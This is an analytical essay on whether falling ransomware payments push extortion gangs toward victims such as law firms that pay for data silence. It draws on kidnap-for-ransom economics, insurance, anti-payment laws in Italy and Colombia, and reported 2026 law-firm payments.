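The best evidence on target displacement online comes from a study of the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty under which countries help each other investigate. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang examined DDoS attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Their university, HKUST (2017), reports that enforcing the treaty reduced attacks on computers in a country by an average of 11.8%, and by up to 68.7% where the country accepted it without reservations. Attacks increased in countries that didn't enforce it. Countries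 that enforced the treaty but opted out of parts of it, such as preserving computer data for foreign investigators, saw no decline. Attackers therefore seem to have noticed which victims could get help from abroad and attacked others instead. This supports the idea that online criminals choose victims strategically, but these attackers were responding to the risk of arrest, not to lower earnings.

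There is less evidence on ransomware itself. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues) describes a notable gap in research on whether police action works. Meurs spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams for his doctorate. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*, police disrupted about half of the groups they targeted, and the groups that continued usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims.

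This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about high-stakes victims, although a less prominent victim can still have a lot to lose. The cause was also different. Being hunted by the police gives a gang good reason to avoid attention, whereas earning less may make it want a victim who is worth more. Still, Meurs's finding is a reason not to assume that displaced extortionists move on to more valuable victims.

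LockBit also kept operating on a smaller scale. Its revenue fell almost 80% after agencies from 12 countries seized its infrastructure in early 2024, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025). But a leaked database shows its affiliates were still negotiating with victims between December 2024 and April 2025.

### Coveware's divided market

All of these ransomware findings concern police action. In October 2025, Coveware made the most direct claim that falling payments change which victims gangs choose. The claim rests on a market split between cheap bulk attacks, such as Akira's, and expensive intrusions into large enterprises. Those companies had fixed the flaws that cheap attacks depend on, so gangs had to impersonate IT support or bribe employees to get in.

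Coveware reasoned that this expense forces gangs to seek "white whales", very large targets that can pay a large ransom. By its account, 99% of the ransomware market had previously been purely opportunistic.

A general fall in payment rates makes expensive attacks less profitable too. Suppose a cheap attack costs $10,000 and has a 25% chance of earning $100,000, for an expected profit of $15,000. A targeted attack costs $200,000 and has a 15% chance of earning $2 million, for an expected profit of $100,000. If both chances fall by two-fifths, the cheap attack still makes $5,000 on average, but the targeted attack loses $20,000. Lower payment rates push gangs towards targeted attacks only if the targets remain more willing to pay than other victims, and Coveware itself reported that large companies were less willing.

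Coveware's figures for that quarter gave its claim little support. The median victim had 362 employees, 27% more than in the previous quarter, yet the average and median payments both fell by about two-thirds. Coveware also described attacks as still "largely opportunistic" and said a real move towards targeted attacks should show in the mix of industries.

Timing is another problem, because the change in victim selection that Coveware described followed the steepest fall in payment rates by about four years. Gangs may have tried easier adjustments first. They may also have discovered that calling help desks was a good way into large companies, in which case they would have moved even if payment rates had never fallen. Barnes notes that an offender who switches because the alternative is more lucrative hasn't been displaced. The same would be true of a gang that turned to law firms because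 AI had made them easy to research.

The theory fits Coveware's prediction of a return to encryption better. Gangs already know how to lock systems, many never stopped, and they can do it to the companies they already attack. Encryption could also bring in large payments. In Coveware's cases from late 2025, the unusually large settlements were typically for decryption. But the very large payments of mid-2026 were over stolen data, which would then have given gangs seeking such payments a reason to keep stealing data.

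Coveware's figures don't yet show a return to encryption either. It confirmed encryption in nearly 90% of cases in the third quarter of 2025, but in only 68% in the fourth. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they do, gangs were moving away from encryption shortly before Coveware predicted its comeback.

Coveware's two predictions also imply different victims. Encryption works well against victims such as manufacturers, so if extortionists responded to falling payments mainly with encryption, they could adapt without shifting towards organisations that hold secrets.

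### What would confirm or refute each type

The types of displacement lead to different predictions about how gangs respond to refusals:

| Type | Expected if refusals cause it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Gangs whose income fell attack more of the kinds of victim that still pay | Those gangs keep the same mix of victims, or changed it before their income fell |
| Tactical | Gangs use more encryption or harassment against the same kinds of victim | Methods stay the same as payment rates fall |
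| Spatial | Attacks increase in countries where more victims pay | Attacks don't follow differences in payment rates between countries |
| Temporal | Gangs strike more often when a stoppage or leak would hurt most | The timing of attacks doesn't change |
| Type of crime | Known extortionists earn more from fraud, spying or selling access | Their other income stays flat or falls |
| Perpetrator | New gangs replace those that quit and attack similar victims | Gangs quit and the number of attacks falls with them |

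If refusals instead led to diffusion of benefits, attacks on organisations that are still likely to pay would also fall. A rise in attacks on law firms would count against that, but it wouldn't prove target displacement, because the attackers could be newcomers who had never attacked anyone else. The best test would follow the same attackers before and after their income fell. Leaked records make this possible in principle, since LockBit's database links affiliates to their victims and negotiations. But the database covers only about four months, all after the police operation, so it can't show whom those affiliates would have attacked when more victims paid.

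## What kidnapping for ransom shows about refusing to pay

Refusals to pay and bans on payment have been used against kidnappers for much longer than against ransomware gangs. Governments have vowed since the 1970s not to pay, and a few have frozen families' assets or made payment a crime. Researchers can therefore look across several decades to see whether kidnappers quit, took other victims or changed their methods. Insurers have had the more modest aim of paying as little as possible.

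### How insurers keep ransoms low

Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, studies kidnapping as a market. In *Kidnap* (2019), she starts by asking why gangs take very few of the millions of people who live and work where kidnapping is a constant threat, and why almost all of those taken come home alive. She also asks why ransoms are often predictable, even though the two sides don't know or trust each other and will probably never deal again.

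Her explanation is insurance. Employers buy cover for staff abroad, and if a gang kidnaps an employee, the insurer's specialists help with the negotiation. Paying a high ransom quickly solves the insurer's immediate problem, but Shortland argues in *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* that it also pushes up later ransoms and draws new kidnappers into the trade. The economist Ronald Coase predicted that when a deal imposes large costs on outsiders and contracts can't easily prevent this, the most efficient arrangement is a single firm that bears all the costs.

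Kidnap insurance comes fairly close to that. All of the 20 or so companies that underwrite or reinsure it have syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, where they share information, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*. Insurers can require an employer to impose a curfew or hire guards. Shortland's paper *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* describes the result as a private regime. Its members have a selfish reason to cooperate, because very profitable ransoms set off kidnapping booms that would ruin the insurance business. This is ransom discipline, meaning coordinated restraint by payers and insurers that keeps ransoms low and predictable.

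Slow bargaining is one way to limit a ransom. A kidnapper doesn't know how much a family or employer can raise, so he looks for clues. A large early offer suggests that there is more to come, while small and shrinking increases over several weeks suggest that the money has run out. Meanwhile, he has to feed and guard the hostage, and the police may find him. The delay is terrible for the hostage, but hurrying can lead the kidnapper to demand more.

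Somali piracy is Shortland's main example. For decades, pirates hijacked a few ships a year and released the hostages after some months for low six-figure sums. Then, she writes in The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, nervous negotiators offered millions to get hostages released sooner, and piracy grew into a threat to global trade. The average ransom doubled between 2009 and 2011. This is only one episode, and pirates may also have been capturing more valuable ships, but the order of events fits her account.

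A large first payment can also lead kidnappers to demand more from the family that paid it. Italian kidnappers took Cesare Casella in January 1988 and asked for eight billion lire, worth about €8 million in 2021. His family paid one billion that August. The kidnappers told them to treat it as a first instalment and asked for two billion more. By June 1989 they were demanding five billion (Barbieri and Mete, 2021, *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*). Casella freed himself after two years.

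Insurers' efforts to keep ransoms low fail when somebody outside their group pays. Shortland writes in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* that governments are the worst offenders, because they have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement more than a cheap one. She writes that their multimillion-dollar payments reliably trigger new kidnappings. Insurers also can't bargain too hard, because talks would break down and nobody would have a reason to buy the cover, as Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) points out.

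### Why a vow to refuse is hard to keep

In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten described kidnapping as a game in which each side anticipates the other's choices. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it roughly as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a sum *D*.
2. The family offers an amount *C*, anywhere from zero to *D*.
3. A low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage even though he gains nothing by it. The probability is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), so it is *a* if the family offers nothing and zero if it meets the demand.
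4. If he keeps his temper, he takes the money and releases the hostage.
5. The police catch him with probability *q*. If they do so after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a penalty *X*.

Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies. The highest demand that the family will meet in full, and the best one for the kidnapper to make, is

*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*).

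Suppose *a* is 0.5, *W* is $3 million and *q* is 10%. The kidnapper then demands about $1.11 million. Paying costs $1 million on average, since the family has a 10% chance of recovering the ransom. Refusing costs $1.5 million on average, so the family pays.

In the formula, the ransom depends on what the family stands to lose, *W*, and not on the family's wealth. Doubling *W* doubles the ransom. In practice wealth limits how much the family can pay, but the ransom still depends on what they stand to lose, as it does with high-stakes victims.

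Suppose the family vows in advance to pay nothing. If the kidnapper believes the vow, he expects no ransom and some risk of prison, so he doesn't take the hostage. But if he takes the hostage anyway, the family must choose between breaking its vow, which costs $1 million, and keeping it, which costs $1.5 million. It will break the vow, and the kidnapper can work that out beforehand. This is the commitment problem. Refusal deters kidnappers only if they believe in it, and the victim has a reason to give in once the threat is real.

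A penalty for paying makes the vow more believable, but not for everyone. If the example includes a $400,000 fine, a family with only $600,000 at stake will reject any demand, because refusing costs it $300,000 on average, less than the fine alone. The family with $3 million at stake will still pay the full ransom, because paying costs it $1.4 million in total, compared with an average of $1.5 million for refusing. Under a fixed penalty, the victims who still pay are therefore those with more to lose.

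Governments have the same problem. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. The United States adopted such a policy towards terrorists in 1973. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and kidnappers took more people while the sales continued. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the research organisation RAND, lists these sales among several reasons kidnappers might not believe the policy. Other kidnappers may never have heard of it, or may want publicity instead of money.

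### Italy freezes families' assets

Italy tried to solve the commitment problem by taking the decision away from families. A law of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and close relatives, which until then they could do at their discretion. Kidnapping for ransom largely disappeared a few years later, and the law is one of the usual explanations.

The timing doesn't support that claim, because most of the decline in kidnappings happened before the law existed. Barbieri and Mete compiled police and published records and found 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. They also think it highly likely that families kept paying after the law was passed.

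Barbieri and Mete give more weight to police and political pressure. Kidnappers faced harsher prison terms, and at Luino the authorities killed all four members of a gang before a planned abduction. Some of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, moved into the cocaine trade, which looks like displacement to another type of crime. But Barbieri and Mete say that the attraction of drugs explains only a limited part of the decline, and gangs that left for a better business would have done so even if every family had kept paying.

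Some families were very determined to pay. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears and demanded ten billion lire. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they got five billion despite the law. The commitment problem is most severe in such cases, because a family in that position will look for any way around a rule.

The law may have changed how kidnappers worked. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, leaving out those in which the hostage died. They expected freezing a family's assets to shorten kidnappings, because the family might find some money quickly but couldn't raise much more by waiting.

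Their main estimate showed no clear effect of the law on how long kidnappings lasted. But they noticed that kidnappings after 1991 fell into two groups, with some ending in a few days and others lasting about 200 days on average. When they allowed for the long upward trend in duration, kidnappings under the law were about three times as likely to end on any given day. They concluded that the law had made some kidnappings longer but had also encouraged express kidnapping, in which a gang takes whatever money it can get at once, for example by marching the victim to a cash machine.

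This is plausible but not well established. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings happened while the law was in force. Detotto and colleagues call the effect on express kidnapping small but statistically significant, yet the marginal effect they report has 47 zeros after the decimal point. A family that pays within a day may also never tell the police, particularly if reporting the kidnapping means losing access to its bank account. The law could therefore have increased express kidnapping without the increase appearing in the records.

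If the pattern is real, it matters for digital extortion because it shows that kidnappers could adapt when large payments became harder to collect without finding victims with more to lose. Some took less money faster, much as Akira did, and others held out longer.

Tougher measures can also make a crime more violent. *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015), a study of Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012, found that hostages died more often after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping. The new penalty was closer to the one for murder, so killing a hostage added less to the punishment a kidnapper faced.

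### A ban in Colombia and a hard line in Argentina

Colombia went further than Italy. Its Law 40 of 1993, as published by the government department Función Pública, set a prison term of one to five years for anyone who took part in a transaction knowing that the proceeds would pay for a hostage's release. The Constitutional Court struck down that clause in 1994.

The court had rejected the principle behind it the year before. In *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) it held that the state could not criminalize a reasonable attempt to save one's own or another person's life and liberty. It said that even a ban without criminal penalties would be unconstitutional and absurd, like forbidding people to die or fall ill. This reasoning depends on a threat to life and liberty, so it would do little to help a company that wants to keep its files out of the news.

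Jenkins writes that the Italian and Colombian measures had "little apparent effect", and reports no shift to other victims or methods in Colombia. But the courts let the Colombian ban stand so briefly that it is better evidence of whether such a law can survive than of what kidnappers would do under one.

Argentina in the early 1970s is the closest precedent for the claim that extortionists move to victims who will pay. Its government took a hard line when urban guerrillas began kidnapping people to press political demands. The guerrillas then turned from government officials to corporate executives, whose employers paid. They first asked companies to fund food for the poor and later asked for cash. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriates, the guerrillas took local employees instead.

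Jenkins says that the hard line may have diverted kidnappers to victims who were worth more, instead of deterring them. This is called target displacement. The guerrillas could easily tell an executive from an official, so they knew in advance who was likely to pay. Still, the companies' money might have attracted them even if the government had been willing to negotiate. The kidnappings stopped only when a military campaign destroyed the guerrilla groups. The campaign also killed or imprisoned many of the regime's other opponents.

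### Whether concessions invite more kidnapping

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best statistical case for refusing. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Its model treats the number of kidnappings as random around an underlying rate, looks for dates when that rate changed, and estimates how kidnappers' earlier successes affected later kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, those successes encouraged 64 to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group, compared with 26 to 57% more over the longer period from 1978.

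Kidnappers still took Americans, but Brandt and colleagues argue that they would have taken more if the United States had conceded more often. The difference in policy wasn't absolute, since kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8% for the ten paying countries.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington think tank New America, reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, and these numbers had no clear link to whether each country's government paid. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, not counting Britain, compared with 25% of their American hostages and 33% of their British ones.

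These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. If twice as many Americans as French citizens worked in dangerous places, 225 American hostages against 143 French would mean a lower risk for each American. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following the same groups of countries over time. But more French citizens might also have been taken hostage because al-Qaeda was growing in North Africa, where many French people live and work. Jenkins suspects that something like this affected their results.

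Jenkins mostly agrees with New America. He found little evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers, and somewhat better evidence that paying encourages them. Both can be true, because a few large payments can convince kidnappers everywhere that kidnapping is profitable, while one country's refusals do little to protect its own citizens if kidnappers can't tell in advance whom they are taking.

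Research at West Point by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, supports this. Jihadists seemed to take whichever Westerners they came across, and nationality mattered afterwards. They killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Hostility to the United States probably explains part of the gap. Ransomware gangs in 2023 also did most of their screening of victims after breaking in. As long as they do, a reputation for refusing to pay will affect how a gang treats a victim more than whether it attacks.

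Jenkins points out that American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with the FBI's help, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the kidnappers usually end up in prison. He concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Most ransomware gangs don't risk prison at home. Shortland says in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* that Russia treats them as little more than "internet startups". Deterring them therefore depends more on victims refusing to pay than deterring kidnappers ever did.

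### Where data differ from hostages

A kidnapper who releases a hostage gives up what he was selling. A ransomware gang that hands over a working key does almost the same, because the victim won't need to buy the key again. But a gang paid not to release stolen data can keep a copy, as LockBit did, so it can always ask for a second payment. Casella's kidnappers could do that only because they still had him.

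This should make silence worth less than a hostage's release. In Selten's game, meeting the demand removes the danger completely. Suppose instead that a law firm would lose $3 million if its files were published, and that paying cuts the chance of this from 50% to 30%. Silence is then worth at most $600,000 to the firm, compared with $1.5 million if paying removed the risk completely. Firms that pay millions for silence must either have far more to lose or trust the gang more than the record justifies.

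Before they pay, families can also ask for proof of life, such as an answer that only the hostage would know. An extortionist can offer similar proof by unlocking one file to show that the key works, or by sending samples to show that the stolen data are real. But a gang cannot prove that it has deleted the data, even if it has, so the Silent Ransom Group could not have given the law firm the proof it asked for.

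The same problem affects a gang's reputation. If a gang kills hostages after payment, the next family will hear about it and hesitate to pay. If it sells bad decryption keys, response firms soon notice. But a gang that secretly keeps data after payment can seem reliable until the police seize its servers or a rival leaks its files.

The number of victims also matters. A hostage needs food, guards and a hiding place. In Detotto and colleagues' Sardinian data, kidnappings of several people together were about three times as likely to end on any given day as kidnappings of one person, presumably because groups are harder to hold. Stolen files cost almost nothing to keep, so a gang such as CL0P can threaten thousands of organisations at once. Slow bargaining wears down a kidnapper but has little effect on a data thief. If the gang has also locked the victim's systems, delay mostly hurts the victim.

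A gang with many victims can also make an example of those who refuse to pay. Shortland writes that terrorists who hold several hostages often torture or kill the ones whose governments won't negotiate, to put pressure on the other governments. Leak sites work similarly. When a gang publishes one company's files, others in negotiation can see what they risk by refusing. A refusal still denies the gang money, but it also helps the gang pressure the next victim, which partly offsets the benefit to everyone else.

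Digital payers also have no equivalent of the Lloyd's club. According to Shortland, cyber insurers at first paid small ransoms without question to get their clients back in business. Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl note in *Insurance as Crime Governance* that some people now see generous insurance-funded payments as a major contributor to ransomware, while many think insurers should be part of the solution. The smaller average payments at Cowbell suggest that an individual insurer can bargain well for its own clients, but this isn't coordination across the market, and a single insurer has little reason to hold out for the benefit of its competitors' clients.

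Such coordination is especially hard for victims who are paying for silence, because a firm that pays to keep a breach out of the news is unlikely to tell other firms what it paid. The Silent Ransom Group kept sales-style records, so it could use every negotiation to learn what the next victim might pay, while most of its victims were negotiating for the first time.

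## Fiduciary and reputational exposure: who pays for silence

Some law firms have reportedly paid millions of dollars for a promise to delete stolen data, which no gang can prove it has kept. According to Premise 3, they pay because of their fiduciary and reputational exposure. That exposure includes several kinds of loss, and a payment can reduce only some of them.

### What a payment can relieve

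A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty that requires someone such as a lawyer or fund manager to put the client's interests before their own. Professional secrecy is the narrower duty to keep confidential what a client or patient has revealed. By the time a ransom demand arrives, the victim may already have broken both duties by failing to protect the files. Paying can't reverse that, but it might limit the harm to the client.

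Paying a ransom doesn't remove the duties to notify regulators and the people affected, because the theft itself usually triggers them. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Must Embed Cybersecurity in Governance to Protect Data* (2026) notes that lawyers may also have an ethical duty to tell affected clients promptly how far a breach went.

Reputational loss comes partly from people learning of the breach and partly from what the files contain. A firm that has to tell its clients about a breach can't pay to keep it secret from them, but it can still pay in the hope that future clients won't hear of it and that nobody will see the files.

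A company's intolerance of downtime is unrelated to the sensitivity of its data. In *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*, Hinton (2026) separates insurance claims arising from encryption, which interrupts the business, from those arising from data theft, which leads to notification costs, privacy claims and regulatory trouble. A company that restores everything from backups can still face all the consequences of data theft.

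| Source of loss | Effect of paying for silence | Effect of buying a key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Doesn't undo the failure, but may spare clients further harm | None |
| Breach of professional secrecy | The gang has the secrets but may not spread them | None |
| Duty to notify | None | None |
| Reputation: the fact of the breach | Helps only with people the victim needn't tell | May shorten a visible outage |
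| Reputation: the contents of the files | Helps if the gang keeps its word | None |
| Downtime | None | Ends it sooner if the key works |

Extortionists can still use notification rules to put pressure on a victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says they have done this with strict disclosure rules, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day rule for listed companies. This works mainly on a victim who hopes to avoid disclosing, because once the victim has told everyone it must, the gang can no longer threaten to tell them. If a victim pays and then illegally stays silent, the gang can threaten to reveal that the victim broke the law.

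### Four organisations and a breach that is already public

Suppose a gang copies all the files of a law firm, a fund manager, a psychotherapy clinic and a hospital, and also locks the hospital's systems.

A law firm's files might include merger plans, the weak points of a client's lawsuit and executives' tax records. Publishing them could hurt many clients at once, and the firm's business depends on their trust. Downtime would also cost the firm money but is unlikely to be its main worry.

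The fund manager's fiduciary duty is mainly about money. Its trading positions may need to stay secret for only a few weeks, because rivals can do little with them after that. This makes a gang's promise of silence worth more, since the gang is more likely to stay quiet for a month than forever. Investors' names and bank details remain sensitive for much longer. Taking the ransom from the fund would also make investors pay for the manager's mistake.

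For a small therapy clinic, secrecy matters more than anything else. Therapy notes can harm a patient decades later, so a gang's promise to delete them would have to hold for a lifetime. But the clinic has little money, and most of the harm would fall on its patients, so it might refuse a demand that they would gladly have pooled their money to pay. A victim can therefore hold very sensitive data and still be worth little to an extortionist. If the clinic refuses, the gang could demand money from each patient instead.

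The hospital also holds confidential medical information, but while its wards can't work, it needs a decryption key more than it needs the attackers' silence. According to Coveware's report on the second quarter of 2026, hospitals can suffer outsized disruption because they tolerate downtime badly and often have little capacity to respond. If the hospital had good backups, its position would be closer to the clinic's, though it would have more money.

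A victim whose breach is already public has less reason to pay, because only the contents of the files are still secret. Jones Day, a large American law firm, was in roughly this position in 2026. It had notified all affected clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jones Day Law Firm Says Hackers Accessed Some Clients’ Data*, and reportedly refused to pay. A gang loses part of its leverage when it names a victim, so it has a reason to wait until negotiations fail. The victim can remove that part of the leverage sooner by announcing the breach itself.

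A victim will pay for silence only if it expects publication to hurt it much more than the disclosures it must make anyway.

### The case for paying

Let *L* be a firm's loss if the gang publishes its files, *p*₀ the chance of publication if it refuses and *p*₁ the chance if it pays. Paying a ransom *D* makes financial sense if

*D* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

The formula leaves out the costs of investigating the breach, notifying people and settling many lawsuits, because the firm bears them whether or not it pays the ransom. The law firm Orrick agreed to pay $8 million to settle claims over a breach that exposed the data of more than 600,000 people, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Law firm Orrick agrees to $8 mln settlement* (2024). That is about $13 a person. The claims arose from the theft itself and an alleged delay in notifying people, so a promise of silence would probably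 not have prevented them.

Insurance lowers the loss at which paying a ransom is worthwhile for the victim. According to *Ни денег, ни гарантий* (Antipov, 2026), the trade publication The Insurer reported that the law firm WilmerHale paid at least $18 million, of which its insurer CNA covered $10 million. Suppose that paying cut the chance of publication from 90% to 30%. An uninsured firm should then pay $18 million only if publication would cost it more than $30 million. If an insurer covers $10 million, the firm spends only $8 million of its own, and the threshold falls to about $13 million. A large payment therefore does not prove an equally large exposure.

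A firm may also have reasons to pay that don't depend on its own losses. If the files reveal where a witness is hiding, loyalty to the client might require the firm to try anything that could prevent their publication. Even a delay can help. A client whose merger becomes public in six weeks needs the files kept secret only until then, and the gang has some reason to comply, because publishing a paying victim's files would discourage the next victim from paying.

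Victims may also pay for worse reasons. Canopius, an insurer, says in its *Luna Moth Report* (Luna Moth is another name for the Silent Ransom Group) that the risks to reputation and client relationships often make payment "feel like the path of least resistance". According to Coveware, first-time victims are also strongly prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A partner who imagines the headlines may pay a lot for even a small reduction in the risk.

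### What a promise to delete is worth

Before the police seized LockBit's servers, many lawyers and response firms advised victims to pay. They reasoned that the gang had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises and rarely published data after payment. Coveware now says this advice rested on assumptions about criminals that nobody could check.

LockBit kept files that victims had paid it to delete. That doesn't show it published them, so many victims may still have got what they mainly wanted, which was to avoid publication. But stored data can get out later if a member steals it, a rival breaks in or the police seize it. The leak of the Silent Ransom Group's chats exposed paying victims in this way, without the gang having to break its word.

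Paying one gang also doesn't stop another from publishing its own copy of the data. Coveware says that thieves often take the same company data more than once in a year. Suppose two gangs each have a copy, and each would independently publish it with a probability of 50% if unpaid. The chance that at least one publishes is 75%. Paying one gang, even one that keeps its word, reduces this only to 50%. If only one gang had the data, the same payment would remove the entire 50% risk, so the second copy halves the reduction in risk that the payment buys.

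*Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reproduces a sample extortion letter in which the Silent Ransom Group offers victims a video of the stolen files being deleted. Such a video cannot show that no other copy exists. The gang also claims in the letter to have been inside the victim's network for weeks, although Mandiant found that many of its attacks took less than a business day from first contact to extortion. The claim may have been true in that case, but a victim has no good reason to assume so.

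Goodwin Procter's case shows that paying a ransom can fail to keep a breach secret. The law firm reportedly paid about $10 million. But according to Antipov, the Texas attorney general's office reported on 31 July that the breach had affected at least 1,550 people in the state, and the press reported the ransom a week later. The breach was Goodwin's third disclosed cyber incident since 2021.

Examples like this over-represent failures, because a payment that bought complete silence wouldn't make the news. Martin found that some of the organisations named in the leaked chats had never publicly acknowledged a breach. If they paid, they probably got some months of public silence, until October 2026.

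### Partners who decide about clients' secrets

The secrets at risk usually belong to someone other than the people deciding whether to pay. Suppose a gang demands $5 million from a law firm, and paying would cut the chance of publication by 60 percentage points. If publication would cost the firm $2 million and a client $20 million, paying would reduce the firm's expected loss by $1.2 million and the client's by $12 million. The firm would refuse, although the client would want it to pay.

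Conversely, if the files mainly embarrass the partners, the firm might pay $5 million to protect its own reputation, while the client gains nothing from the payment and would much rather know about the breach at once. A client who knows can change its negotiating position, warn its own customers or move its work to another firm. The risk of losing that work gives the partners a reason to delay telling the client.

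Partners in a law firm are especially conflicted because they owe the client loyalty, but the firm's losses reduce their own income. Directors of an ordinary company generally owe their duties to the company, not its customers, so the law may resolve the conflict in the company's favour. The person whose mistake caused the breach can also be among those deciding how to respond. Coveware warns senior partners in an open letter that they may cause the breach themselves.

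Extortionists exploit this conflict. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) reports that Silent Ransom Group calls a victim's employees or clients to push the victim into negotiating. That threat is strong only if the clients don't already know about the theft. Coveware calls transparent communication with clients the antidote. This is good advice for a firm with ordinary files, but it doesn't help much if publishing the files would ruin somebody.

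Delaying disclosure of a breach can create liabilities of its own. Bloomberg Government's *Wiley Rein Sued for Exposing Sensitive Info After Cyberattack* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that hackers had access to the Washington law firm Wiley Rein for about eight months, and that the firm found out in June 2025 but stayed quiet until March 2026. Nothing in the allegations suggests that the firm paid anyone, but a firm that stays quiet for nine months while it hopes a ransom will solve the problem could face the same complaint.

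### CL0P's five mass thefts

CL0P's campaigns show what happened to payment for silence among companies in general. The gang's method was to buy knowledge of an unpatched flaw in widely used business software and copy data from as many of the software's users as possible before anyone noticed. It then tried to extort each of them separately. Coveware estimates the results as follows:

| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share who paid |
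| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Many | No rate given; engagement among CL0P's lowest |

CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars from its first campaign, while knowledge of the Accellion flaw reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. About 25 victims paid, which would put the average payment at around a million dollars or more. In 2021 victims often couldn't tell what the gang had taken, regulators were still working out how to enforce notification rules, and many companies saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away.

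By 2025 many companies wouldn't even reply, which gave the gang no opening to bargain. Few victims paid other gangs after mass thefts either, including the 2024 thefts from customers of the data-storage company Snowflake and the 2025 attacks on customer-records systems. Coveware attributes most of the 2025 attacks to ShinyHunters.

The count of zero payments for Cleo covers only victims who hired Coveware, so others may have paid. Still, the decline is too large for a few uncounted payments to explain.

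### The Silent Ransom Group's campaign

The Silent Ransom Group has done far better with stolen data. According to the FBI, it has been active since at least 2022 and has consistently attacked American law firms since spring 2023, though it has also hit insurers, financial firms and healthcare organisations. Steen (2026), writing for the consultancy S-RM, reports that the group's activity peaked in spring 2025 and has increased markedly since early 2026, with opening demands often in the millions.

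The gang was already targeting law firms in 2023, when more than a third of Coveware's clients were still paying, so it can't have been reacting to the record-low payment rates of 2025 and 2026. It could have been reacting to the steeper fall of 2021, or it may have found that law firms paid well.

Between January and May 2026, Reams and colleagues identified dozens of the gang's targets in professional, legal and financial services. The gang gave victims three days to start negotiating. It threatened to contact their employees and clients and then publish everything, and warned of lawsuits, regulatory fines and lost deals. It listed fines among the reasons to pay, although a payment can't prevent fines for the original breach.

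The sample letter also warns that the victim's share price will fall, but American law firms are generally partnerships with no traded shares. Although the copy is anonymised and the victim may not have been a law firm, the wording looks more like a general template than a careful study of one victim's fears.

Coveware forecasts that the gang and its imitators will eventually affect most of the Am Law 100, the hundred American law firms with the highest revenue. Coveware sells help to victims and admits that the letter containing this forecast is meant to frighten. But breaches are common. Law360's *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches* (2026) adds two big firms to the dozens of incidents at American law firms that year.

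### What individual firms reportedly paid

Most information about individual payments comes from The Insurer's unnamed sources. Legal Cheek's *Weil reportedly pays up to $20 million after hackers steal client data* (2026) repeats The Insurer's report that Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid within three days of the demand. *Dyr nota vid cyberattacker mot internationella advokatbyråer* (Karpmyr, 2026) repeats The Insurer's reports about several other firms. This repetition makes the payments look better confirmed than they are.

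| Firm | Reported outcome | What the firm has said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weil | Paid $18 million to $20 million in May 2026 | No comment on payment |
| WilmerHale | Paid at least $18 million | Disclosed a breach |
| Goodwin Procter | Paid about $10 million | Confirmed a breach |
| Jones Day | Refused | Hackers accessed some clients' data; it notified them |
| Mayer Brown | The gang claimed an attack and a leak | An employee emailed a few documents to an impostor |

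The three reported payments total at least $46 million. Karpmyr also cites the legal news site Non-Billable, which puts ransoms paid in 2026 at $50 million or more. The two figures are compatible, since both are minimums and the second may include other victims.

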